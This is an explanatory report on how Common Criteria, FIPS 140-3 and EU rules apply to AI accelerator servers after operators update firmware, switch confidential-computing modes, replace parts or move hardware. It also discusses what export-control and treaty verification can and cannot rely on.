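# Certification of AI hardware when operators change its configuration

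## AI hardware, its settings and its certificates

To certify AI hardware, an independent body examines the chips and servers that train and run AI models, then issues a certificate stating that a specific version, configured in a specific way, meets certain security requirements. Governments and customers rely on these certificates, and governments sometimes attach conditions of use to a sale. The hardware then goes to a company that runs it for years, updating software, switching modes, replacing broken parts, connecting machines to one another and occasionally moving them. How much a regulator, customer or treaty partner can still rely on the certificate after such changes depends first on what the hardware consists of and who can alter it.

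### From chip to cluster

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of machine learning, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. It splits this work among thousands of small processing units that run at the same time. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were developed from chips that drew three-dimensional scenes in video games. An accelerator needs an ordinary processor (CPU) to send it data, along with memory, power, cooling and a network.

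NVIDIA, the leading maker of accelerators, builds its Rubin platform by joining chips into progressively larger units. Two Rubin GPUs and one CPU form a module, and two modules form a tray that slides into a rack. A full rack holds 72 GPUs and the switches that connect them. Each GPU can exchange data with the others at 3.6 terabytes per second, fast enough for software to treat the rack as one large accelerator. NVIDIA combines eight racks into a SuperPOD. Ethernet switches extend the system to tens of thousands of GPUs and can spread work across data centres in different places. NVIDIA therefore treats the data centre, rather than the server, as the unit of computing. A certifier must first decide whether the product is the chip, the tray, the rack or the whole site.

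### What can change after delivery

The configuration of installed hardware is everything about it that someone can alter after manufacture. The parts closest to the silicon are the hardest to alter. A chip contains fuses, microscopic links that the manufacturer can blow once to store a permanent value. In every H100, a data-centre GPU, NVIDIA burns a private cryptographic key into fuses to give the device its identity. The operator, the company or body that runs the hardware after delivery, has no ordinary way to rewrite the key, but it can replace the whole part and does so when a GPU fails. *Install the B200 GPU baseboard*, a service instruction for one of Lenovo's servers, lists a torque screwdriver and a long Torx bit among the tools, and says that the technician might have to update firmware or drivers afterwards. A routine repair can therefore bring in a device with a different identity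 and change the software around it.

Firmware is low-level software that is stored on a device, starts it and controls its functions. The manufacturer writes it and the operator's administrator installs it. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* covers the server's CPUs, its GPUs, the switches between GPUs and the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that staff use to manage the server remotely. An administrator with the right password can update firmware over the network, including on several servers from one list. New firmware takes effect only after a restart, and for some components only after someone cuts the power entirely, so the stored version and the running version may differ for a while. The usual reason for an update is to fix a fault. The release described in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* included security updates for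 the GPU tray, fixed a memory leak in the management controller and updated the keys that determine which software the server accepts at start-up.

Drivers are the programs through which an operating system uses the GPU. Whoever administers the operating system can change them, and on a rented machine the administrator is often the customer. A common reason to change drivers is to get new functions. For example, NVIDIA requires driver release 570 or later and firmware 1.7.0 or later for a protected mode in which eight GPUs of the H100's generation work together.

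Changing a chip's operating mode may need no new software. NVIDIA's H100 supports confidential computing, a set of hardware protections that keep data and code private while the chip processes them, even from the machine's operator. It has three settings. The first turns protection on, which activates the GPU's internal firewalls and disables its performance counters, since an attacker could infer secrets from them. The second turns protection off, so the GPU runs as an ordinary accelerator. The third, for developers, imitates the protected workflow but disables the security and turns the counters back on, so that programmers can find out what slows their code. The operator's host system sends the command to change modes, and the new mode takes effect after a reset. Operators can have innocent reasons to leave the protected mode, such as debugging or speed. In NVIDIA's early measurements,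 encryption limited traffic between CPU and GPU to roughly 4 gigabytes per second.

Administrators can also divide a single GPU into as many as seven separate parts. NVIDIA suggests using seven parts during the day to answer users' requests with trained models, and one large part at night for training. A GPU on that schedule changes configuration twice a day as part of normal operation.

The operator's administrators control the host around the accelerator, which includes the server's start-up settings, its operating system, and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers. They may need to change the host's settings when a customer requests confidential computing. Lenovo Press' *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* calls for specific start-up settings on Intel machines before the protection can work. Software versions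 matter too. For one single-GPU protected mode, NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* give minimum versions for the GPU firmware, the core of the host's operating system and the customer's operating system. An administrator who rolls back any one of these can lose the protected mode.

The operator also controls the network links, and software now changes many of them automatically. When a switch in a Rubin rack goes offline, traffic takes another route. Staff can remove a switch tray or update the switches' software while the rack is running. NVIDIA offers these features so that maintenance need not interrupt a job. Operators also make larger changes deliberately, such as cabling two data halls together because a customer wants to train a bigger model.

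The operator can also move the hardware, perhaps because a lease has run out or another site has spare power, without changing any chip, firmware version or setting. Smugglers exploit this. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a reported case involving 2,400 AI chips. The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought the chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China.

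When a customer's contract ends, the operator will sell the free hours to another customer, and may do so without moving or altering the hardware. The change of customer can still have legal consequences. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that, under a US rule of November 2026, chips already installed abroad can need fresh authorisation if the data centre begins to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

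### Why governments want to govern hardware

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating computing power ("compute") rather than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect the training of a large model because it requires physical facilities that use a lot of electricity. Governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers. The number of operations in a training run can be counted, and it roughly indicates what the resulting model can do.

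Export control is the most developed use of this lever. In October 2022 and again in October 2023, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, using chip performance to determine which chips were covered. CNAS observes that neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds the chips after export or how they use them, so the controls fall on harmless buyers as well as dangerous ones. Ansari similarly points out that the controls rely on someone being able to check the end user and end use later, but provide no way to do so.

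A second purpose of certification is to support reporting thresholds. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required reports on computing clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. NVIDIA rates a Rubin GPU at 3.5 × 10^16 operations per second for training in its low-precision number format, so about forty racks would have exceeded the computing threshold. The same racks would have fallen outside the definition if the links between them were slow enough. Ansari finds that the EU and US schemes rely on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical check.

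Governments might also want to verify an agreement with one another, but the familiar analogy with nuclear inspection has a flaw. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a prohibited computation from a permitted one.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden capacity. They consider the search for hidden capacity the weakest point, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Certificates and signed reports apply to the monitored facilities, where inspectors know that the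 chips exist but not what the operator has done to them since the last visit. They do not help inspectors find undeclared data centres.

Many proposals would build part of the checking into the hardware. CNAS defines a hardware-enabled mechanism as a secure component in an AI chip or related hardware that helps carry out a governance policy, for instance by restricting use or supplying evidence of compliance. One example is a chip that answers timed signals from known servers, so that officials can calculate its maximum distance from them. Another is a chip that slows down or stops when its licence expires. The terminology is unsettled, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats "on-chip governance mechanisms" and "hardware-enabled governance mechanisms" as overlapping terms and groups both under FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). FlexHEG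 is a family of designs whose rules an international authority could update remotely.

Sources disagree about how close such mechanisms are to use. CNAS stresses that similar mechanisms already keep unauthorised applications off iPhones and let Google check remotely that chips in its data centres are intact, and that current AI chips contain many of the necessary features. Ansari rates the feasibility of twenty mechanisms and concludes that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because CNAS concedes that commercial mechanisms do not usually withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the machine, and an operator under a treaty may be such an attacker.

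### Four roles and two kinds of certificate

The manufacturer designs the hardware, sets its keys and issues its firmware. A certifier examines a version of the product and publishes a judgement on it. After delivery, the operator runs the machines and controls most of their settings. The relying party is whoever acts on a certificate or on a report from the hardware, such as a hospital about to upload patient records, an export official or the other side in a treaty. One organisation can fill several of these roles. NVIDIA makes the H100, vouches for its identity and runs an online service that checks its reports, so a customer who uses that service places much trust in one company. The relation between operator and relying party is the difficult one, because the operator has administrator and physical access to the machines and is often the party whose conduct is in question.

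"Certificate" has two meanings in this field. A product certificate is a certification body's statement that a product version, set up in a stated way, met stated requirements. It concerns a type of product and reports a judgement that people reached by examining specimens and documents. A digital certificate is a signed data file that ties a cryptographic key to a particular device or organisation. Software checks it in a fraction of a second, without assessing security. When a customer's software verifies an H100's digital certificate, it establishes that NVIDIA made that GPU, and a further query establishes that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate. Neither check reveals which firmware the GPU is running or whether its protections are on. A product certificate can describe the secure settings in detail, but it doesn't identify the machine in a given rack.

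A product certificate and a digital certificate can both be valid even when the party relying on them doesn't know the hardware's current state. Suppose a certifier examines a server running one version of its firmware in protected mode, assuming it will be kept in a locked room. Over the next eighteen months, the operator installs two security releases, replaces a failed GPU, turns off protected mode for a week of debugging and connects the rack to a larger cluster. The product certificate still accurately describes what the certifier examined, and the replacement GPU has a genuine digital certificate of its own, but a regulator deciding whether to trust the server needs to know its state now. Attestation, a signed report in which the hardware gives its identity and a cryptographic summary of its software and settings, can supply part of that information. Forbidding all changes would be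 a poor substitute, because an operator who kept the examined firmware to preserve the certificate would also keep the faults that the manufacturer has since fixed.

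## What a product certificate claims and assumes

Two certification systems are relevant to AI hardware. Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international method for evaluating the security of almost any computing product. FIPS 140-3 is a US and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and guard keys. In both systems, a laboratory examines the product and a government body issues the certificate. Both certificates come with conditions that an operator can stop meeting without breaking anything or telling anyone.

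### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

A vendor or distributor begins by applying to a certification body, which in Germany is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). One of its certificates, BSI (2025), covers a family of smart-card chips made by Infineon. A smart-card chip is far simpler than a GPU, but a server would go through the same steps.

The vendor first has to define the target of evaluation, which is the exact product to be examined. Infineon's target included eleven chip variants of one hardware version, four firmware versions and a choice of software libraries. It excluded two pieces of software that Infineon can supply with the chip, so a buyer of the certified product may also run code that the laboratory did not evaluate.

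The vendor then writes a security target, a document that sets out what the product protects, from whom and by what means. It often follows a protection profile, a template for a whole class of products. In these documents, a threat is something the product has to counter, and the laboratory tests whether it does. An environmental assumption is a condition outside the product that the laboratory takes as given and doesn't test. For example, the laboratory has to try opening the case if the documents list a burglar with a screwdriver as a threat, but not if they assume the product is in a locked room.

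The threats and assumptions lead to objectives. The product must meet some of these, such as refusing firmware that lacks a valid signature. The environment, meaning the building and the people who install and run the product, must meet the others. The vendor turns the product's objectives into detailed requirements, mostly from a standard catalogue, and the laboratory checks the product against them. The objectives for the environment remain instructions to whoever runs the product.

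The security target also sets how thoroughly the laboratory will examine the product. Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL 1 to EAL 7. They measure the depth of the examination rather than the strength of the product, so a product with modest security claims can still reach a high level. Infineon's chip reached EAL 5 with additions, and EAL 6 for some of its functions.

Testing follows the claims closely. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme, prescribes many of the tests in advance. For servers that log their administrators' actions, NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026) has the evaluator identify the commands that affect security and check that each one is logged. The evaluator then tries to delete the log without authorization, and fills the storage to see whether the oldest records are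 overwritten as the vendor claims. For one method of generating RSA encryption keys, the evaluator has the product generate 25 key pairs for each combination of settings and compares them with the output of a trusted implementation. Such tests can show that a function works on the sample in the laboratory, but they aren't designed to find out what an owner might do with the machine later.

In the Infineon case, a private laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, finished the evaluation on 17 July 2025. BSI checked the work against its other evaluations and issued the certificate on 5 August, with a 40-page report. How much of the result other governments accept depends on their agreements. A European agreement recognises everything in the Infineon certificate, while the worldwide arrangement recognises it only up to EAL 2, plus the vendor's procedures for handling flaws. A treaty partner outside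 the European agreement would therefore not have to accept the remaining findings.

### The certificate as a conditional statement

A footnote on the Infineon certificate limits its reach. It confines the result to "the specific version and release of the product in its evaluated configuration". In the accompanying report, BSI adds that the result is valid on condition that users follow the guidance on configuration and operation, and that the product runs in the specified environment. These clauses give the certificate a conditional form, which other Common Criteria certificates share:

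*If the version is v, the configuration lies in the evaluated set C and the assumptions A hold, then the evaluation supports the security claims S.*

For a server, v would be a hardware revision together with a firmware release. C would contain the settings that the vendor's guidance permits, and an administrator could switch between them freely. The evaluated configuration is therefore often a set of arrangements rather than a single one. The set A might include the assumptions that the server is in a locked room and that its administrator is honest. The claim S might be that the server will not start with altered firmware. S can also be narrower than a buyer expects. For example, BSI's report on the Infineon chip gives no rating for the algorithms that encrypt and decrypt data.

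An operator who leaves C, or lets A lapse, loses the certificate's support for S, and any support for S must then come from elsewhere. S may still be true, and concluding from the lapse alone that it is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. If an engineer certifies a bridge for lorries of up to 40 tonnes, a 45-tonne lorry may well cross safely, but the driver can't cite the certificate as a reason to think so.

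Three changes to a certified server show the difference. If the operator installs a security release that the laboratory never saw, the version is no longer v, but S is probably still true and the server may be safer than before. If the operator uses a setting that turns off signature checks on firmware, the configuration is no longer in C and S is now false, but anyone could establish that S is false from what the setting does, without a certificate. If a contractor spends a night alone in the server room, A has failed, but the contractor may have touched nothing, and the certificate cannot be used to find out.

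It makes more sense for a regulator to treat a departure from C as a reason to ask for fresh evidence about S than to treat it as a violation or ignore it. Treating every departure as a violation would punish operators for installing security fixes, and ignoring departures would mean relying on a certificate that no longer applies. The kind of evidence needed depends on which condition failed, because hardware can report its firmware version and many of its settings but not whether an administrator is honest.

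S is not certain even when every condition holds. BSI gives no warranty and does not endorse the product. It notes that attack methods improve, so a product that resisted attack in 2025 may not do so later. When someone builds the certified product into a larger system, BSI recommends a reassessment about once a year. It reserves the right to revoke the certificate, especially if an exploitable vulnerability is found. Otherwise, the certificate expires on 4 August 2030.

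### The US profile for computing platforms

NIAP's profile is the obvious template for an AI server. Version 2.0, dated 16 April 2026, covers hardware, from tablets to servers, that supports firmware updates and can host general-purpose operating systems, virtualisation systems or several applications. NIAP lists graphics processors, host processors, network controllers and storage devices, along with their firmware, as typical components of a platform. For servers, it explicitly includes any management controller that updates the platform's firmware. This is sensible because an attacker who controlled this small computer could change much of the software beneath the operating system.

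The boundary excludes what NIAP calls tenant software, which includes operating systems, hypervisors and applications. It also excludes GPU drivers, because they run as part of the operating system, even though NVIDIA's protected mode for eight GPUs requires a minimum driver release. A certificate under the profile could therefore cover the GPU's firmware but omit software that the GPU's protections depend on. Network devices have a separate profile, and a server's certificate would not cover the Ethernet switches that join racks into a cluster. An operator that cabled two halls of certified servers together would change the servers' environment but nothing inside the target of evaluation.

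NIAP lists nine threats within the boundary. They include attackers who come in over the network, hide permanently in firmware, supply a false update or run hostile code as a tenant. Another is unauthorised reconfiguration, in which an attacker might activate dormant subsystems, disable hardware functions or alter the way the machine starts. This threat covers only unauthorised changes, so an administrator who makes the same changes with a valid password is not an attacker under the profile.

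NIAP also makes nine assumptions, some about the root of trust (the part of a chip that its other security checks depend on) and others about the site and its staff. Different parties could make different assumptions false.

| What NIAP takes as given | Who could make it false |
|---|---|
| The first set-up at the site is correct and follows the organisation's policy | Operator |
| The site gives the physical protection that the use case calls for | Operator |
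| The manufacturer issues timely firmware updates and administrators install them | Manufacturer or operator |
| Administrators are trustworthy and act in the organisation's interest | Operator |
| Ordinary users who are physically present do not try to subvert the machine (not in every use case) | Operator's staff and visitors |
| The manufacturer's root signing key is secure | Manufacturer, or a thief |
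| The roots of trust contain no malicious functions | Manufacturer |
| The components are sound at construction, and nobody tampers with the machine before delivery | Manufacturer, suppliers or carriers |
| The developers and builders are not hostile | Manufacturer |

The operator or people on its premises could make five of the nine assumptions false after the laboratory has finished. The first row covers only the initial configuration, which NIAP assumes is correct. NIAP makes no separate assumption about the configuration a year later and relies on the administrators' good conduct instead.

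NIAP assigns each of the profile's nine assumptions to one of three objectives for the environment. One assumption falls under physical protection, one under the manufacturer's care of its supply chain, and seven under the objective that the administrator is not careless, wilfully negligent or hostile. Some of these assignments are odd. For example, no administrator in a data hall can keep the manufacturer's signing key secret. Even without the odd ones, the profile depends more on the administrator's good conduct than on anything else outside the machine.

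The assumption about updates also conflicts with a certificate that applies to a single version. Suppose v is release 1.0 and the manufacturer publishes release 1.1 to repair a fault. If the operator installs 1.1, which is ordinary good practice, the product is no longer version v, but if the operator stays with 1.0, it breaks the assumption about updates in A. Either way, the certificate's conditions fail at the first security update unless the certification body extends the certificate under its rules for changed products.

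The vendor's choice of use case determines how much physical protection the laboratory tests. One use case, for servers in a physically secure environment, describes a machine in a data centre whose administrators work through a management controller, remotely or at a console. For this use case, NIAP adds requirements for an audit log and for checking administrators' identity, but none for physical protection, because it assumes that the data centre provides that protection.

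The audit log has to record all administrative actions, with the time, the person or process responsible and the outcome. An operator could use it to investigate its own staff. An outside party would learn less from it, because the profile treats deletion by an administrator as authorised and allows new records to overwrite the oldest when storage is full. The vendor may offer to send the records to a separate machine, but whether that helps an outsider depends on who controls that machine.

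A stricter use case for servers adds physical protections. It applies where the surroundings don't protect the machine, or where a data centre's own policy requires more protection. A server that meets the stricter case also meets the milder one. Two servers could therefore hold certificates under the same profile after quite different examinations, and a relying party who knows only the profile's name can't tell which use case the certificate covers.

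### Conditions on a FIPS 140-3 certificate

FIPS 140-3 is narrower and covers only cryptographic modules. A module can be a whole device, part of a chip or a software library, and the vendor defines its boundary. An accredited laboratory tests the module, then the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian partner review the results and validate the module at one of four security levels. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive data with cryptography, so vendors have a strong commercial reason to apply.

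The conditions appear partly on the certificate and partly in the module's security policy, a public document that describes the module and how to set it up and run it. AMD's security policy for a single cryptographic coprocessor is 48 pages long (AMD, 2025).

The standard classifies a module's operating environment by how freely someone can change the code in it. A non-modifiable environment accepts no new code. A limited one accepts only updates that pass a cryptographic check, as device firmware often does. A modifiable one, such as an ordinary operating system, lets users load other programs. For a software module, the certificate names the systems on which the laboratory tested it. The vendor may state that the module also runs on other systems, but NIST does not claim that it works correctly there. A common caveat on certificates restricts the validation to the module's approved mode,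 in which its security functions use only approved algorithms.

A FIPS certificate is also a conditional. The version is the validated one, C contains the approved mode and the prescribed set-up, and the tested environment makes up much of A. According to NIST (2025), a vendor may label a product as compliant so long as the product uses the validated version of the module throughout its life cycle. The agencies have not tested the module's reliability, and they give no warranty. FIPS certificates have time limits too. For example, NIST's *Certificate #4955*, for a firmware module at Level 2, has a sunset date of 27 January 2030.

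The certificate also covers only the module, not the rest of the server. An AI server with a validated module can still run an altered hypervisor, because the hypervisor is outside the module's boundary.

### Certificates for accelerators and their neighbours

*NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a notice from Corsec, the consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the validation, reports that the H100 received certificate 5446 at Level 2. At that level, a hardware module must show signs of physical tampering and distinguish its users' roles, but it need not detect and respond to intrusions. The notice does not give the firmware version or conditions of use, so a customer would have to look them up in the security policy before relying on the certificate. The validation concerns cryptography, so a regulator could not learn from it where an H100 is, how many operations the chip has performed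 or whether its confidential-computing mode is on.

The H100's validation appears to have taken at least two years from the start of testing. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, a third-party copy of NIST's list of modules under test, shows the H100 with the date 22 February 2024. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026), which covers February 2026, ends at number 5164, dated 20 February. NIST numbers certificates in date order, so certificate 5446 was presumably issued later. By then NVIDIA was already selling the H100's successors.

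A component of a newer NVIDIA platform, the module "NVIDIA Vera PSC", was also awaiting or undergoing NIST's review between 21 August and 6 November 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026). Vera is the CPU that NVIDIA pairs with its Rubin GPUs. The module no longer appears in NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) of 26 November, which displays 173 modules and withholds eight. It may have received its certificate, left the process without one or become one of the eight withheld modules.

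NIST's *IUT List* (2026), which shows modules still at the laboratory, contained 225 modules on 28 November, none of them from NVIDIA. It included AMD's Versal ACAP, a chip that combines processors with reprogrammable logic. An entry on the list is weak evidence of anything, because NIST provides the list as "a marketing service for vendors" and has no detailed information about the modules on it.

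The two lists are more informative about the parts that surround an accelerator. They include two generations of iLO, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's server management controller, a security chip from STMicroelectronics, solid-state drives from several makers, and cryptographic software for Linux. If these modules pass, a single AI server could contain half a dozen validated modules, each with its own version, conditions and expiry date. Together, their certificates would not certify the server, and someone would still have to examine how the parts work together.

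A Common Criteria certificate under NIAP's profile would come closer to that, because the profile covers the whole platform. The profile mentions graphics processors, so a vendor could submit a GPU server for evaluation, but the mention does not mean that any particular server has passed.

### Mild assumptions and hostile operators

A long-standing objection to Common Criteria is that a product can earn a certificate because its security target excludes the difficult attackers by assumption. NIAP's profile is open to this objection because NIAP does not expect a platform to defend itself against a malicious administrator who tries to bypass its security. This is reasonable for a company that buys servers for its own use, because the administrators are its employees and it wants protection from outsiders. For an export official or a treaty partner, however, the administrators work for the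 organisation whose conduct is in doubt. CNAS's concession about well-funded attackers with physical access applies here too.

The schemes disclose their assumptions openly. BSI requires certificate holders to refer to the full report when they advertise the certificate, and to give customers the report, the security target and the user guidance. A buyer who puts a server in an unlocked room and still cites the certificate can fairly be said to have misread it. But the evaluation explicitly didn't consider a hostile operator, so it gives the export official no evidence about one.

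Common Criteria evaluations can also be stricter and treat the holder of a device as an attacker. NIAP's stricter use case requires physical protections, and the Infineon certificate goes further. Someone who holds a smart card may well be the person who wants to break it, so Infineon's claims include protection against snooping and modification. The laboratory analysed the chip's vulnerabilities at the highest grade in Common Criteria, which assumes attackers with great skill and resources.

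It is less clear that anyone could do the same for an AI server. The Infineon chip is a 16-bit controller, while a rack of accelerators contains many chips, cables and separately updated programs, any of which an attacker might exploit. An evaluation that rigorous seems more feasible for the small security processor inside an accelerator than for the whole rack. NIAP's stricter use case adds locks and seals but still assumes that administrators are trustworthy.

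A vendor could not make its certificate cover a hostile operator by adding that threat to its own security target. NIAP requires exact conformance to the profile, which bars vendors from adding requirements that the profile does not provide for. Governments that want certificates to cover attacks by the operator would have to commission a different profile that lists the administrator as a threat.

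## Which changes leave a certificate in force

Certification schemes sort changes by how much of the original examination they affect. Some changes, such as a switch between two settings that the laboratory examined, stay inside the evaluated configuration, and the certificate still applies. Other changes produce a version that the laboratory never examined, but the certification body accepts it after reading an analysis of the differences. Larger changes need a new evaluation. An operator can usually tell from the published documents whether a setting was evaluated, but normally only the vendor can apply to have a new version accepted.

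### Common Criteria: minor and major changes

The Common Criteria procedure for extending a certificate to a changed product is called assurance continuity. The Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB) maintains the rules, and the Common Criteria website lists a version 3.1 from February 2024. Under the previous version, CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the developer compares the changed product with the certified one, identifies which documents used in the evaluation need revising, tests the new code and writes an impact analysis report. The developer sends the report to the body that issued the original certificate, which decides whether the change is minor or major.

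A change is minor if it affects assurance so little that no independent evaluator needs to repeat any work. The certification body then adds the new version to the public listing and publishes a maintenance report, without issuing a new certificate. If the developer has changed its working methods, such as its delivery procedures, a laboratory checks those first. After a major change, the product goes back to a laboratory, which reuses the earlier results that still apply, and the certification body issues a new certificate.

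The size of a change does not reliably indicate whether it is minor or major. CCDB points out that a change throughout a product may not affect assurance, while a change to one small part may have far-reaching effects. New hardware outside the target of evaluation is probably a minor change if it connects to the product in the same way as before. A change to the claimed security functions is major. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one, so Japan's certification body, IPA, tells developers to compare each new version with the originally certified product as well as with the previous version.

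A change to the assumptions in a security target is likely to be minor if the security requirements stay the same. But where a protection profile demands exact conformance, as NIAP's profile for servers does, even an editorial change to the description of the environment counts as major. A vendor certified under that profile could therefore not reword "locked room" through maintenance.

Maintenance usually ends two years after certification, although a national scheme may shorten or lengthen the period. In Japan, approval of a changed version does not extend the certificate's life, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*. An accelerator that runs for five years could therefore outlast the period in which its vendor can add firmware versions through maintenance.

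Maintenance also does not account for improvements in attack methods. To find out whether an unchanged product still resists attack, the certificate holder has to request a re-assessment, in which the laboratory updates its vulnerability analysis. If the product does worse than before and the holder publishes the report, the certificate keeps its expiry date but the lower resistance becomes public. If the holder keeps the report private, the certification body archives the certificate as no longer valid, so a server can lose its certificate even if its operator has changed nothing.

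The operator has no role in any of this. The developer holds the design documents needed for an impact analysis, and in Germany the sponsor (the vendor or distributor that requested certification) submits the application. In its report on another Infineon chip, BSI (2024) requires the certificate's owner to disclose any vulnerability found later and any security-relevant change at its development or production sites, but does not require an operator to disclose that it has turned off a protection. The public listing shows a regulator which versions the certificate covers, but not which version an operator runs.

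### FIPS 140-3 revalidation

NIST divides changes to a cryptographic module more finely. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) describes twelve kinds of submission, from a correction to the vendor's contact details to a full validation. An accredited laboratory has to make every submission. The vendor supplies the code and documents, the laboratory checks independently that the change fits the chosen category, and the validation authority, which NIST runs with its Canadian partner, decides. The categories that matter most for an AI server are these:

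| Change to the module | What the laboratory does | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to security | Verifies the vendor's claim and tests the affected points | Same certificate and expiry date |
| A new tested operating environment | Runs the full set of regression tests there | Same certificate and expiry date |
| A new enclosure that doesn't affect operation | Tests the enclosure's physical protection | Same certificate and expiry date |
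| Repair of a published vulnerability | Tests the repair and runs selected regression tests | Same certificate and expiry date, but the old version normally comes off it |
| Security changes below 30% | Tests the affected requirements and runs the full set of regression tests | New certificate and expiry date |
| Changes that fit no lesser category | Carries out a full validation | New certificate and expiry date |

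(Regression tests check that functions which worked before a change still work after it.)

The 30% limit applies separately to algorithms, security services, self-tests, security states, and keys and other sensitive parameters. If the vendor changes two of a module's ten approved security services, the change is 20%. This percentage is easy to calculate but is a crude measure of importance, because one of the two services might protect every key in the device. The laboratory's tests partly compensate for this, and the validation authority can reject the vendor's count and demand a full validation.

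The rule for published vulnerabilities can affect an operator that changes neither its software nor its settings. Once the authority validates the repaired version, it normally removes the old one from the certificate, so an operator that postpones the update is then running an unvalidated module. NIST allows exceptions if the vendor can show that instructions in the security policy prevent the problem.

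Older certificates can also lose their active status on a fixed date. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a software vendor's guide, gives 21 September 2026 as the date when all remaining active certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to NIST's historical list. Federal agencies should not include modules on that list in new purchases.

Operators have more freedom when they move a software module to a system on which it was not tested. NIST's porting rules allow a vendor or a user to affirm that an unmodified module still complies in an operating environment that the certificate does not list. The user may not alter the module, because any change ends the validation. A vendor that wants NIST's assurance for the new environment must pay a laboratory to test the module there.

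The value of an affirmation is disputed. wolfSSL, which sells validated cryptographic modules, criticises vendors who tell customers that a "vendor affirmed" environment is good enough. It accepts that some users may need nothing more, but thinks the practice could damage trust in the programme. wolfSSL has a commercial interest in the stricter view, but it is right that an affirmed environment rests on someone's word rather than a laboratory's results. For an AI server, this distinction matters mostly for encryption software on the host, because the module inside a GPU is tied to the hardware and firmware versions on its certificate.

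An operator can do little for itself beyond affirming a new environment. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024), an earlier edition, covers the validation authority, the laboratories and the vendors, and says buyers "may also be interested". The revalidation rules don't require an operator to report that it has left the approved mode or installed an unlisted version.

### The European scheme

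European Union members share a certification scheme based on Common Criteria, known as the EUCC. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published an early draft of the scheme as *Cybersecurity Certification* (2020). The European Commission adopted the final rules in January 2024, and they have applied since 27 February 2025. The scheme has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high".

The EUCC keeps the distinction between minor and major changes. The certificate holder submits an application with an impact analysis report, and the certification body decides whether to maintain the certificate or require a re-evaluation. The holder must also report vulnerabilities discovered later, and national authorities supervise both holders and certification bodies.

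The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the law behind the scheme, allows any person or company to complain to the body that issued a certificate. The international Common Criteria rules don't provide this right. An operator could use it if it found a certified server accepting unsigned firmware. The operator still could not apply to have its own modified version of the server accepted, and the scheme does not require it to report changes it makes to the settings.

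### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most hardware and software sold in the Union, certified or not. Under the Act, a change to a product creates new duties if it is a "substantial modification". This means a change made after the product has gone on the market that either affects compliance with the Act's essential security requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product.

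Anyone other than the manufacturer who substantially modifies a product and then makes it available on the market takes on a manufacturer's duties. These duties cover the modified part, or the whole product if the modification affects the security of the whole. Suppose a dealer buys used GPU servers, replaces the management firmware with its own and sells the servers in Europe. If the new firmware affects compliance, the dealer has to assess the servers, keep technical documentation and handle vulnerabilities, as a manufacturer would.

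A data-centre company that makes the same change to servers it keeps does not become a manufacturer, because it does not supply them to anyone. Selling computing time on them looks more like providing a service than supplying a product, although leasing whole racks to a customer would be harder to classify. The Act therefore covers people who modify hardware and supply it to others, but mostly does not cover operators who modify it for their own use.

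It also leaves out much routine maintenance. According to the Act's recitals, a security update that reduces risk without changing the product's intended purpose is not a substantial modification. The Act does not apply to spare parts that replace identical components and that the maker builds to the same specifications.

The Act entered into force in December 2024. The provisions on bodies that assess conformity began to apply on 11 June 2026. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The main obligations, including those of a person who makes a substantial modification, start on 11 December 2027. Servers already on the market by then will come under the main requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, so what counts as substantial will matter for many installed servers.

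### Security updates and certified versions

Suppose a vendor releases firmware on 1 March to fix a security flaw in a server's start-up checks, and the certification body accepts the new version on 1 September. For those six months, the operator can run either the certified version, which has a known flaw, or the fixed version, which isn't yet certified. CCDB can't guarantee a short wait, because a bug fix may count as either a minor or a major change.

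A regulator that wants operators to install the fix has to decide what to rely on during those six months. One approach is to certify each version, as the schemes traditionally do. Another is to certify the vendor's process for producing and distributing updates.

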